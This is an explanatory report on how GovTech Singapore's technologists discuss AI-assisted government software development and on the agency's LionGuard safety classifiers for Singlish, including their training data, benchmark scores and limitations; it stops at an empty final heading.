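# What GovTech Singapore's technologists say in public about large language models and responsible AI

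## Who is speaking, and what they have published

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) builds and runs software for Singapore's government. Its products include Singpass, the digital identity residents use to log in to public services. Since 2023 it has also given public officers tools that run on large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and generate text, including code, in response to a prompt.

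Several of GovTech's technologists publicly discuss how government should use large language models (LLMs). Chang Sau Sheong, the agency's Chief Technology Officer and a Deputy Chief Executive, writes and speaks about how LLMs affect government software development. Shaun Khoo, Jessica Foo and Gabriel Chua, who have all worked on responsible AI at the agency, argue for safety filters made for local speech and for testing each application before release. Nearly everything these technologists have published concerns their own employer's work.

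### From the National Computer Board to GovTech

Singapore set up the National Computer Board in 1981 to bring computers into government and develop a local IT industry. According to Chang's *My Tech Adventures in the Public Sector* (2024), the Board and its successors posted teams to individual agencies to manage their IT departments and large projects. Those teams hired vendors to build the systems. Some engagements lasted decades, and the approach stayed the same when a public tender brought in a new vendor. The state ended up without hands-on knowledge of its own important systems.

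Chang gave dates for this in an interview from about early 2025 with Ula Rutkowska, a researcher at Apolitical, an online network for public servants. He said the government outsourced heavily from the 1990s to the early 2010s, began to bring technical expertise back in-house around 2014 and 2015, and founded GovTech in 2016. The outsourcing left systems that are 10, 15 or 20 years old, he said, and many depend so heavily on one vendor that updates are difficult and expensive. He estimated that there are thousands of ageing systems by multiplying hundreds of agencies by dozens of systems each, so the figure is only an order of magnitude.

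GovTech kept the old arrangement of posted teams and vendors, and built its own engineering teams alongside it. In 2024 Chang thought there would never be enough in-house engineers to meet every need, and he wanted vendors to develop critical systems jointly with the agency. In a 2026 letter to staff, GovTech's chairman, Chng Kai Fong, wrote that the agency had to stop managing projects that vendors deliver and start owning and running products itself (GovTech, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament that the first of three phases of this change covers 305 officers (MDDI, 2026), out of a staff that Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, put at roughly 3,900. The agency kept or redeployed 102 of them, placed 110 on retraining and apprenticeship paths, and made 93 redundant.

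Chng, the chairman, wrote that this was not an AI-driven downsizing and that the shift began years before the current wave of AI. The push to hire engineers from 2016 onward supports that timing. But the ministry cited the speed of technological change as a reason for not relying on retraining and natural turnover alone.

Chang told Rutkowska that he had set up two organisations inside GovTech to separate building products from building skills. Government Digital Products makes central products that many agencies use. The Government Technology Office resembles the office of a chief technology officer in a company. It brings together "practices" in software engineering, product management, design, AI and data engineering to keep the agency's skills level with the commercial world. Chang was still in charge of both on 19 October 2026, according to GovTech's leadership list, *Our team*.

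The AI Practice, which includes the Responsible AI team, appears to be part of the Government Technology Office, since GovTech's *AI Practice* page is on that office's web domain. If so, Khoo and his colleagues work some levels below Chang in the same chain of command, so their agreement with Chang counts for less than agreement between two independent groups would.

### Chang Sau Sheong

Chang has worked under both regimes he compares. In the late 1990s he spent a couple of years at the National Computer Board, working on the programme to computerise the civil service, then left to found a start-up during the dotcom boom. His *Speaker* page for the Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW) conference lists product engineering teams at PayPal, Yahoo and HP, and five programming books. For more than six years he ran IT and digital transformation at SP Group, Singapore's power and gas utility,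 and also headed its digital business, SP Digital. He then spent eight months at Temasek, the investment company, according to iTnews Asia's *GovTech gets new Deputy Chief Executive*.

He renewed his ties with GovTech in 2017 as a visiting fellow, advising on a system for monitoring government websites. He returned for good in about February 2023, judging by his remark to Rutkowska that his two-year anniversary was coming up. His job then was to modernise old systems, and he said AI became a big focus along the way.

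Chang still writes code, though seldom at work. In his 2024 essay, he says he is happiest when writing it. In January of that year he joined three projects at once in a government hackathon, where teams build prototypes in a short time. This gives him first-hand experience of the tools he writes about, but in building prototypes, which don't have to be maintained for ten years.

### Models, agents and guardrails

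An LLM on its own only returns text. An AI agent is an LLM given tools and some freedom to carry out a task in several steps. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), an explainer for general readers, describes an agent as having an LLM as its reasoning core, a memory that carries context from one step to the next, tools such as a database query or an e-mail account, and a goal. This matters for safety because an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by sending an e-mail, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

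A guardrail is a check outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs. A developer can therefore add one without retraining the model, and can keep it when the agency switches models. Guardrails screen for different things, and Chua's first paper, which he announced on GovTech's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dealt with off-topic prompts, where a user pushes an application beyond its intended purpose.

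A moderation classifier is a guardrail that scores text for categories of harm, such as hate or sexual content. GovTech's *LionGuard* is a family of these classifiers built for Singapore's mix of languages. In its public demonstration, a visitor types in a sentence and gets a score for each category. The classifier only produces scores, so someone must choose the cut-off at which an application refuses text. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent messages.

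### The Responsible AI team

According to his website in April 2026, Khoo is a Staff Data Scientist, the technical lead of the Responsible AI team and, since January 2026, Assistant Head of the AI Practice. Under him, the team's work has included LionGuard and a framework for the risks of AI agents, as well as the methods behind Litmus, the agency's tool for testing applications, and Sentinel, its tool for adding guardrails to them. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and quantitative social science at Columbia, and worked as a data scientist for the Ministry of Manpower before turning to AI safety.

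For part of this time, Khoo also held a post in the digital ministry's National AI Group. In *Work Experience*, an older page, he writes that he drafted the rules on generative AI for the entire public sector and made sure agencies complied. He therefore helped write the rules and also led work on tools that help agencies meet them. This gave him an unusually close view of what agencies struggle with, but it also means that demand for his team's tools is not entirely independent of decisions he helped make. By April 2026, he described the ministry post as a past role.

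Jessica Foo speaks publicly for the team. GovTech's November 2025 explainer quotes its Responsible AI lead only as "Jessica", but Jessica Foo is the name on the team's papers, including the first LionGuard paper, which she wrote with Khoo. She led the team in November 2025 but may have changed posts since.

Chua has left GovTech. He was a data scientist there and one of the developers of LionGuard 2 when Thian reported on its launch for the trade publication GovInsider, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. A later event notice, Lorong AI's *Quality at Speed*, lists a Gabriel Chua as a Developer Experience Engineer for Asia-Pacific at OpenAI. The notice does not mention GovTech, but the earlier work it describes, on LLM systems and applied responsible AI, matches his. He was in the OpenAI job by 14 April 2026, when Startup Grants India listed a session with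 him on Codex, the company's coding tool. He published his comparisons of LionGuard 2 with OpenAI's moderation service while he was still at GovTech.

### Pair, AIBots and 150,000 officers

The AI tool that most of Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officers know is Pair, a chatbot for drafting, research and analysis. Open Government Products, a division of GovTech that works independently, began building it about a month after OpenAI announced ChatGPT. In *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)*, Puthucheary (2023), then the minister in charge of GovTech, said Pair had about 4,000 registered users in July 2023 and stated the rule that officers remain responsible for the accuracy of whatever they produce with AI. Pair's main advantage over a commercial chatbot is that officers are allowed to use it with more sensitive documents. According to GovTech's developer portal, they may use Pair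 with documents classified up to "Restricted" and "Sensitive Normal", but may put only public data into ChatGPT.

Use has grown quickly, although the counts measure different things. In late 2024, Chang gave a figure of 55,000 users in 148 agencies, half of them active (GovInsider, *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*). By May 2025, about 100,000 officers used Pair, about 50,000 of them regularly (Abdullah, 2025, *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*). The newest dated figure, from June 2026, is that more than half of all officers were regular users (The Star, 2026, *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*).

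That agrees with the 78,517 monthly active users on Pair's website. "Monthly active" usually means anyone who opened the product at least once in the month, which is a low bar for regular use. The website also gives a figure of 832,280 hours saved per month, which is the number of active users multiplied by 10.6, almost to the hour. The team most likely assumes a fixed saving for each user, in which case the total reflects only how many people use Pair and doesn't measure how much time it saves them.

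Chang told Rutkowska that at a typical hackathon 12 teams out of 15 would be working on the same idea, a tool to summarise documents. GovTech therefore built AIBots, a single platform on which an agency can upload its documents and get a chatbot that summarises them or answers questions about them. On its *AIBots* page, GovTech promises a working bot in under 15 minutes. Officers had made thousands of experimental bots by May 2025. In *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026), GovTech counted more than 22,000 officers in over 130 agencies who had built their own tools with AIBots or OwnselfGather, a separate product, but it gave no figure for either alone.

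As of June 2026, some public officers were testing the AI Assistant Desk, a suite of AI tools expected to be released more widely later in the year, according to HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*. GovTech was building an accompanying registry to record who owns each AI agent and what it does.

These figures show how many people the agency's choices about AI can affect, but not how many applications go through the Responsible AI team's tests and filters. Khoo writes that Litmus and Sentinel serve the whole public sector, which describes who may use them but not how many agencies do.

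### The kinds of text, and what each can bear

Chang's fullest statements are personal essays, including one on agentic engineering, the practice of building software by directing AI agents. These essays are the best evidence of what he thinks and decent evidence of what happened to him, but poor evidence that his way of working succeeds elsewhere. His slides for vendors seeking government contracts are a guide to what GovTech will ask of those firms, whether or not the reasoning behind those requests is sound.

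He also writes for newspapers. In *Red, amber or green*, a commentary in The Business Times, Chang (2026) recommends that companies use a scheme from Singapore's courts. Green covers tools that help people use the courts, such as translation in small claims cases. Amber covers tools that may shape the arguments a judge hears, and red covers AI that decides cases or predicts their outcome. Chang argues that the limit should depend on the task, not the tool. The same software may summarise an annual report and a patient's history before surgery, but an omission in the second can do far more harm. The commentary doesn't promote a GovTech product, so it is a useful check on what he believes when he isn't presenting his own work.

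People speak less guardedly in interviews and podcasts, but hosts seldom press them. Apolitical had put Chang on its Government AI 100 list for 2025, and nobody challenges his account in the published interview. His admissions there deserve more trust than the successes he claims. He said the biggest obstacle to moving AI projects beyond the pilot stage was a shortage of people with the right skills, and an agency gains nothing by inventing such a shortage. His criticism of the outsourcing years is a less damaging admission, because it also supports the reorganisation he was hired to lead.

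Articles on GovTech's own website are the weakest evidence on any disputed point. The November 2025 explainer states flatly that humans keep oversight of all AI-assisted decisions that affect citizens, but cites no audit or count to support this. Foo, quoted in the same article, was more careful. She began to say that following the agency's principles guarantees responsible use, then corrected herself to "more assured".

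The team's papers are the strongest material, because they describe methods and report results that others can try to reproduce, but they have not all had the same scrutiny. Khoo lists the first LionGuard paper in the industry track of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, and three others at workshops, which usually have lighter review, at the large machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML. Two more were still preprints awaiting review. Peer review also doesn't remove a team's interest in its own results. When a team builds a filter and also assembles the examples on which it scores well, there is good reason to want someone else to run the test.

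Blog posts by team members give the same results in plainer words, and the trade press then repeats them. Thian's report on LionGuard 2 takes its accuracy figures from Chua and relies on the developers' paper for the lessons they learned. When the same number appears in the paper, the blog post and the news story, it is one measurement, made by the people who built the product.

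## Chang Sau Sheong's case that deciding, not coding, now limits government software

In 2024 and 2025 Chang advised agencies to experiment widely and let GovTech build whatever many of them turned out to need. In Rutkowska's *Inside Singapore's digital transformation* he called this letting a thousand flowers bloom. GovTech lent engineers to officers with ideas, then handed promising pilots back to their agencies to continue in-house or with a vendor. For shared needs it built central tools, including AIBots and a tool that drafts replies to citizens' letters for an officer to edit.

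He was more cautious about AI for programmers. The programme for GovTech Singapore's *STACK 2024 Developer Conference* (2024) lists a talk by him on coding assistants. According to Computer Weekly's *How enterprises can ride the AI coding wave*, he asked whether a team that claimed to work 50% faster would let its chief executive take back 50% of its budget. He said coding is only part of the job, alongside debugging and testing. GovTech's four-month pilot with 70 participants showed an average productivity gain of 24%, but Computer Weekly does not report how productivity was measured or whether there was a comparison group.

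By 2026 Chang's main concern had moved from the speed of coding to the work around it. In a long essay on agentic engineering, posted on Medium that year, he argues that AI agents can now produce software faster than organisations can decide what to build and then check and approve the result. He draws on GovTech's AI strategy for software engineering and on conversations with engineers and industry leaders, most of whom he doesn't name.

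### Five levels of AI engineering

Chang borrows a scale from the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro to describe how much of the work AI does. Chang's version differs from the original, which the software developer Willison (2026) summarised in January.

| Level | Chang | Shapiro, as summarised by Willison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not used) | Autocomplete, or snippets pasted from a chatbot |
| 1 | Autocomplete | AI writes minor snippets and a human reviews them fully |
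| 2 | An assistant carries out multi-step tasks across files | A human works in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | An agent takes a task from the backlog to deployment | AI writes most of the code and a human reviews it full-time |
| 4 | Specialised agents work together and humans coordinate them | Humans work on specifications and plans while agents do the rest |
| 5 | The organisation describes an outcome and agents build the system | Specifications go in and software comes out, with no human inside the process |

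Chang places GovTech's engineering teams at level 2, preparing for level 3. At an industry briefing on 19 May 2026, he said most public agencies were also experimenting at level 2, according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026).

Chang's scale measures what the AI can do, while Shapiro's measures how closely a human checks it. Chang reports that some GovTech engineers have stopped writing code by hand, which would put them at level 3 or above on Shapiro's scale. Chang calls level 5 theoretical, but Willison describes a small team at the software company StrongDM that already works this way. Nobody on the team reads the code, and they spend most of their effort on testing and simulation.

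Chang sees the scale as a practical way to stop an organisation from pursuing the highest level for every system. He would let systems that are cheap to rebuild move towards level 3 or 4, but keep critical national infrastructure at level 2 with stronger controls.

### When approval takes longer than building

Chang gives the example of a new public service that a team builds and tests with AI agents in two weeks. The security review then takes three weeks, procurement approval for the hosting takes a month, and the data governance review takes two weeks. Finally, a committee that meets once a quarter has to sign off.

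If the steps run one after another and the team has just missed a committee meeting, the service takes about 24 weeks to launch. Halving the build time would save one week, or about 4%. Monthly committee meetings would save almost nine weeks, over a third of the total.

Chang says he sees this pattern emerging, but he names no project and gives no measured waiting times. He also writes that approvals used to be a small fraction of the timeline, when building took months. His own figures make that doubtful, because the approvals add up to about 22 weeks, which would be nearly half the total even for a project that took six months to build. Slow approval seems to be an old problem that faster coding has made more noticeable.

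He suggests keeping the checks but building approval into hosting environments, so that an application that meets set criteria can go live without its own review. Low-risk applications could follow a fast track, and teams could approve more of their own work, subject to later audits. He wants the same treatment for GovTech's choice of coding tools, which change faster than central approval can keep up with. An audit after launch may be enough for an internal dashboard, but it is a poor substitute for a prior check on a system that pays benefits, where a mistake can affect people before an audit finds it.

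In this argument, "deciding" includes choosing what to build, checking that the result is right, and giving permission to release it. A faster committee speeds up only the permission. Choosing and checking take skilled people's time, and changing a meeting schedule doesn't give them more of it.

### Whether specifications will outlast code

The second shift Chang describes is in what an organisation should keep. If AI can rewrite a program on demand, possibly in another programming language, the code matters less than the specification of what it must do. He would also preserve the history of decisions, including which options a team rejected and why. Government systems run for decades, and officials may have to explain a rule long after the people who wrote it have left.

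Chang also presents the case for keeping code, rather than specifications, as the main record of a system. Code is unambiguous and anyone can run and test it, while specifications leave things out and become outdated as the system changes. AI can also write a specification from code, so an agency could keep the code and generate the specification when it needs one. He thinks code may remain the better record for old systems full of special cases and regulatory logic, and that agencies may need to keep both, using AI to keep them consistent.

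Accountability is also a problem. Today an auditor can trace a fault to a particular change and the engineer who approved it. If agents regenerate the code, the auditor also has to find out who wrote the specification, who accepted the agent's interpretation of it, and who checked the new version.

GovTech's work on old systems shows why the case for keeping code is strong. Chang describes systems so tangled that no single person understands how all the parts depend on each other. GovTech has built Graphiqode for these systems. It analyses existing code, maps its dependencies, extracts the business rules and writes documentation, which engineers then give to AI agents that improve or rebuild the system. The work has to start from the code because no adequate specification exists. If Graphiqode extracts a rule incorrectly, the error may pass into the rebuilt system, and few people know the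 original well enough to notice. Chang accepts that a team must understand an old system before it can judge what AI does to it.

### Smaller teams and supervisory engineering

Government digital projects typically start with a product manager, a designer, a technical lead and several engineers. Chang expects more projects to start with one person, who builds a prototype with AI and tests it with users. Engineers would join only once the idea had proved worthwhile, so a failed idea would take up days instead of months. He asks how an agency should plan its staffing if three people with AI can deliver what used to take fifteen.

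Chang posed that ratio as a question rather than a measured result. His evidence for smaller teams is a handful of cases. In one, which he described at the May briefing, a data scientist on his staff built an application without a product manager or developer.

If Chang is right, the government's contracts will have to change too. A vendor that offers twenty engineers has less to sell when five in-house engineers with AI can do the same work. He suggests paying vendors for results instead of effort. He also suggests that agencies consider, each time they renew a software subscription, whether they could build the small part they use. He excludes products such as identity management and e-mail because they would be too much work to secure and maintain.

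Chang says the engineers who remain have a new job, which he calls supervisory engineering. They direct, check and correct AI's work instead of writing the code themselves. The job involves writing precise specifications, choosing which tasks to delegate, and spotting faults in long changes they didn't write. Chang compares it to air traffic control. He worries that supervising several agents at once will exhaust people used to long stretches of concentration, and says there is no established training for the role.

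Chang is hopeful about junior engineers, who have fewer habits to unlearn, and more worried about senior ones. He recalls persuading a C programmer to try Java. The man wrote C in Java syntax and concluded that Java was no good. Senior engineers who use an AI agent as a quicker way to look things up may dismiss it in the same way. Chang plans hackathons and protected learning time for them. He isn't ready to make AI skills a formal job requirement, but he doesn't rule it out.

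His strongest warning comes from his own work. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a program he hadn't touched for months. The agent found the right files, made the changes and ran the tests, and he approved the result. Afterwards he realised he didn't understand what had changed or why it worked. If it had broken a week later, he would have had to start from scratch.

Chang suggests making engineers write the specification before the agent writes the code, and giving them regular time for hands-on programming. Both use up some of the time AI saves. Smaller teams make the problem worse because they leave fewer people who might understand the system when its supervisor is away.

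### Building the rules into the platform

A product manager at GovTech once built a working tool over a weekend with an AI coding assistant and showed it to Chang. It used real data and solved a problem the manager's team had waited months for engineers to fix. But it had no security review, no tests and no maintenance plan, and nobody else knew it existed. Building software this way, by describing it to an AI and often without being able to read the code, is called vibe coding. At the May briefing, Chang said letting non-technical officers build software had opened a Pandora's box.

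His answer is to put the rules into the platform officers build on. He argues that teams under deadline pressure skip manual checklists but can't skip a check that runs automatically whenever they deploy. A speaker on GovTech's tools similarly says in GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore's platform helps agencies find the right tools* that the secure way should be the convenient way. Officers can use Rabbit Deploy, a testing environment, to put a vibe-coded prototype on the government's commercial cloud in a few clicks. So far, Rabbit Deploy handles simpler applications well.

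In the full process Chang describes, a prototype also goes into a central catalogue, so that the agency knows it exists, and automated scans check it for security flaws. Engineers take over if the idea gets approval and funding. The process would have caught most of the weekend tool's problems, but only if its maker had used the platform.

GovTech also uses code classification, which means grading the sensitivity of source code separately from the data the system holds. A tax system holds confidential records, but the code that lays out its web pages may reveal nothing about any taxpayer. If the code took the same grade as the data, engineers could not enter it into an AI model hosted outside the government's most secure systems. Chang says GovTech has approved the practice and its teams use it, though the policy for code that GovTech writes for other agencies still needs clarifying. He calls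 code "typically" lower risk, but it can contain passwords left in by mistake or the thresholds that trigger a fraud check.

Risk depends on more than the grade of the code. Chang contrasts Claude Code, using a model hosted in Singapore and allowed only to read files, with GitHub's Copilot, using an overseas model and given broad access. He calls the task of finding an acceptable combination "governance as graph traversal". The graph is a network in which each point is a choice, such as the tool, the model's location or its permissions, and the rules determine which choices may be joined. A team may proceed if it can find a permitted path through the network. This is more flexible than approving or banning a whole product, but someone has to revise the network every time a tool or model changes, and Chang doesn't explain who would do that.

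He also leaves open whether to treat agents as technical systems or as team members. An organisation that sees an agent as a system will limit its access, monitor it and prepare to undo its changes. One that sees it as a colleague will brief it on local standards and give it more freedom as its work improves. Chang expects GovTech to do both. The choice also affects blame, since a security flaw could count as either an infrastructure failure or a worker's poor performance.

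GovTech's version of the briefing is the Agent Prime Directives, a centrally managed collection of instructions, reusable skills and reference material that any team can give its coding agent. The collection includes the security controls in IM8, the government's internal rules for IT systems. The engineers who no longer write code by hand work with Claude Code and these directives. GovTech plans to extend the directives to specifications and verification.

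Chang wants people to review the results in proportion to risk, measured by what a system would cost to rebuild and how much harm its failure would do. People would still review high-risk national systems, but would look more at how the system behaves than at each line of code. For low-risk systems, they might check only the specification and the quality of the tests. He admits that the hard part is telling which systems are low-risk and which only appear to be.

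GovTech's review tool, Prelude, looks for bugs and security flaws in code written by people or AI. GovTech plans to add automatic repairs and checks against IM8. Engineers have rated roughly half of Prelude's comments as good catches or helpful. That is respectable for a tool that assists a reviewer, but the ratings cover only the faults Prelude reported. An agency would also need to know how many it missed before letting it replace a reviewer.

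GovTech is also talking to researchers about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that code meets its specification. A proof covers every case the specification describes, not just those someone thought to test. But it can't show that the specification itself is right, so if the specification contains a wrong eligibility rule, code that follows the rule will still pass.

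### Evidence from programmers' output

When GovTech tried out coding assistants, heavy users of Copilot made twice as many merge requests as light users. A merge request, which GitHub calls a pull request, is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is added to the codebase. The comparison doesn't show that Copilot caused the difference, because busy programmers may use it more.

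An outside study shows how large that problem can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption. They then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months.

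Output per developer did double, but only after ten months. Starting to use AI raised it by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used the tools more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much, because some of their other methods gave much smaller gains.

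Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests roughly tripled and the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses slower damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

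This supports Chang's claim that checking becomes the limit, but it also points to a risk in his remedy. The company let machines take over much of the reviewing as the load grew. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Chang's risk tiers would do this if GovTech sets them before the volume of changes grows.

The study also supports his caution about old systems. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so a government with thousands of ageing systems should expect a smaller gain.

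Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether more code leads to more finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work unsupervised, which can't release software themselves. Without them, code changes rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

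The researchers attribute the gap to how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where any value below 1 means that more of one input adds little without more of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the code AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an infinite supply of code raises it by only 26%.

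That is close to a mathematical version of Chang's argument, but the human work in the study is mostly reviewing, testing and launching. The data leave out internal and enterprise software, and neither study measured the kind of official approvals in his 24-week example. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and use AI to cut red tape around approvals, but the study didn't test either measure.

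Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use during the applications' first three months. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Either way, the number of applications is a weak measure of their value. Chang agrees and writes that government should judge AI by results such as shorter waits for permits. But his figures for GovTech's own coding tools are counts of merge requests and ratings of review comments.

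## The case for safety filters built on Singapore's own speech

As agencies build more AI applications, they have a greater need for filters that keep abusive text out. GovTech's Responsible AI team argues that the best-known filters work poorly in Singapore. In their 2024 paper on LionGuard, Foo and Khoo write that most moderation takes a Western view of safety and handles Singlish poorly. Singlish is the everyday English-based speech that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words.

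One of their examples is "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals. It comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, so a filter trained mainly on foreign text is unlikely to have learned it. Singlish can also mix languages within a word, as in "chionging", which adds the English "-ing" to a Chinese verb for rushing. According to Thian, Chua wrote in a blog post on LionGuard 2 that Western companies' filters fall short because Singaporeans use several languages, speak Singlish and often switch between languages.

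A filter could fail in Singapore because it doesn't recognize local words, or because it draws the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. LionGuard mostly addresses the first problem. Its seven categories are hate, harassment, encouraging public harm, encouraging self-harm, sexual content, toxic language and violence. Foo and Khoo took Singapore's internet codes into account, but each category has a counterpart in at least one of the filters from OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw unit and Meta.

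### How the team made the first LionGuard

Foo and Khoo collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on three Singapore sections of Reddit and on Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a local forum notorious for misogyny and xenophobia. Few of the comments were unsafe, so the researchers took 69,000 from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest.

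They then had LLMs label the texts. In the prompt, they explained local slang, gave labelled examples and told the model to go through the categories one by one, with a reason for each answer. To choose the labellers, they tried four models on 200 difficult texts that the team had labelled itself. Meta's Llama 2 marked almost everything as unsafe. For example, it labelled a comment about po chai pills, a stomach remedy, as a possible reference to sexual enhancement drugs. The researchers dropped Llama 2 and kept GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They trained the main classifier, which sorts text into safe and unsafe, only on the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.

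LionGuard has two parts. The first, an embedding model called BGE Large, turns each text into a list of numbers, x, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The second, a ridge classifier, computes a score, w·x + b. The weights w set how much each number counts towards "unsafe". Training chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of text i. The second term penalises large weights, so that the classifier doesn't rely too heavily on any one number. Foo and Khoo trained one classifier for the safe/unsafe decision and one for each category. A small neural network did no better than this simple method.

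### Results against commercial filters

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. Changing the cut-off for flagging a text tends to raise one and lower the other, so Foo and Khoo used PR-AUC, which combines precision and recall across all cut-offs and has a maximum of 1.

On the safe/unsafe task, LionGuard scored 0.819, against 0.675 for OpenAI's filter, 0.588 for Google's Perspective API and 0.459 for Meta's LlamaGuard. The published claim that LionGuard is at least 14% better refers to its 14-point lead over OpenAI's filter. The claim of up to 51% on individual categories refers to violence, where LionGuard scored 0.514 and LlamaGuard 0.005. Against the best rival in each category, LionGuard's lead ranged from 2 points for self-harm to about 48 for toxic language. Some of these scores rest on very little data.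 The dataset had 82 self-harm texts, and the test used 15% of the dataset, so it included only about a dozen of them.

At a cut-off of 0.5, LionGuard detected 81% of the unsafe texts and OpenAI's filter detected 56%. But 37% of the texts LionGuard flagged were safe, compared with 26% of those flagged by OpenAI's filter.

In Foo and Khoo's examples, LionGuard correctly flagged a comment that referred to Indian nationals as "ceca", called them dogs and mocked them for replying from extra accounts. The other three filters missed it. LionGuard missed a comment that called Malaysians leeches for living in Singapore as permanent residents but turning down citizenship. OpenAI's filter and LlamaGuard both flagged it. That insult is in plain English, which suggests that an agency might do better with both a local filter and a general one than with either alone.

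The three LLMs also labelled the test texts, so the results measure how well each filter reproduces those models' judgement. LionGuard, unlike its rivals, had learned from their labels. To check the labels, Foo and Khoo had 95 Singapore residents label 11,997 of the texts, with three people labelling each text. The three people all agreed on whether a text was safe only 53% of the time. Where the people all agreed and the LLMs all agreed, the two groups gave the same answer 94% of the time, but that covers just 3,332 texts, presumably the easier ones. Only 3% of the residents were Indian and 5% Malay, so few belonged to the groups that several of the slurs target.

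### LionGuard 2

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the two-part design but replaced the embedding model with a multilingual one from OpenAI. They trained the new classifier on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from the same local forums. Three newer LLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the texts.

The new version has six categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, physical violence and other misconduct. Four of them have two levels of severity. For hate, level 1 is discriminatory language and level 2 is hate speech. The classifier gives two probabilities for such a category:

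p₁ = P(level 1 or above), p₂ = P(level 2), with p₂ ≤ p₁

A text with p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3 is probably discriminatory but probably not hate speech. An agency could block only level 2. A separate output rates the text as safe or unsafe overall, and this rating conflicts with the category scores in about 4% of cases.

LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on one ordinary processor. Most of the delay comes from the embedding step, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. The classifier is 3.2 megabytes, and the team can retrain it in under two minutes. In a pilot, the team fine-tuned LlamaGuard on Singlish. The fine-tuned model scored four points higher than the small classifier on a Singlish test, but took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip.

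The strongest evidence for local data comes from an experiment in which only the training texts changed. Trained on Singaporean comments alone, the classifier had an average F1 score of 80.3%. With public English datasets alone, it managed 45.3%, and with both, 81.5%. F1 combines precision P and recall R at a single cut-off:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with six commercial and open filters on 17 benchmarks, including their own RabakBench, GovTech's test set for local languages. On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% for Singlish, and the next best filter, Amazon's, scored 69.6%. In Tamil it scored 66.6%, behind Google's filter at 73.4%. The team added machine-translated training texts to improve its Tamil, but the scores fell sharply. The team suspects that the LLM that translated them softened the abuse or missed the context.

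One of the 17 benchmarks, SGHateCheck, is a partly independent check. This 2024 set of tests for hate speech in Singapore's languages came from a group that included Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a co-author of LionGuard 2. On its Singlish tests, LionGuard 2 scored 98.8% and OpenAI's filter 89.6%. The first LionGuard had led on its own forum comments, but on this test, which other people wrote, an updated version scored 45.5%, the lowest of all eight filters.

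LionGuard 2 may also flag text too readily. It came first on the two general English benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, which don't test for false alarms. On the two that also contain safe text, it came second and seventh out of eight.

### Slang that dates and embeddings that change

Foo and Khoo acknowledge that their data reflect Singlish at one point in time and that it will change. They propose updating the slang in the labelling prompt and labelling new comments. This takes little effort, but someone has to notice the new slang first. For LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues divided their own data by date, which gives some indication of how well the filter handles change. It scored 77.0% on that test, well above the other filters tested.

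A change of embedding model is a more abrupt risk, because the classifier works only with the embeddings it was trained on. Tan and colleagues tested six embedding models with the same classifier design. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, OpenAI's model scored 88.1% and the next best scored 64.2%. Much of LionGuard 2's success therefore depended on one company's product, and the team would have to retrain and retest the filter if OpenAI changed that model.

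Version 2.1 switches from OpenAI to Google's gemini-embedding-001 model, according to GovTech's demonstration page. A "lite" version uses EmbeddingGemma, a smaller Google model that developers can download and run themselves. GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection on Hugging Face lists all three versions as updated on 18 November 2025. The team can switch suppliers, but an agency can't assume that the OpenAI version's scores still apply after a switch. Versions 2 and 2.1 also send every text to an outside company, which the lite version avoids.

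### RabakBench and the newer general filters

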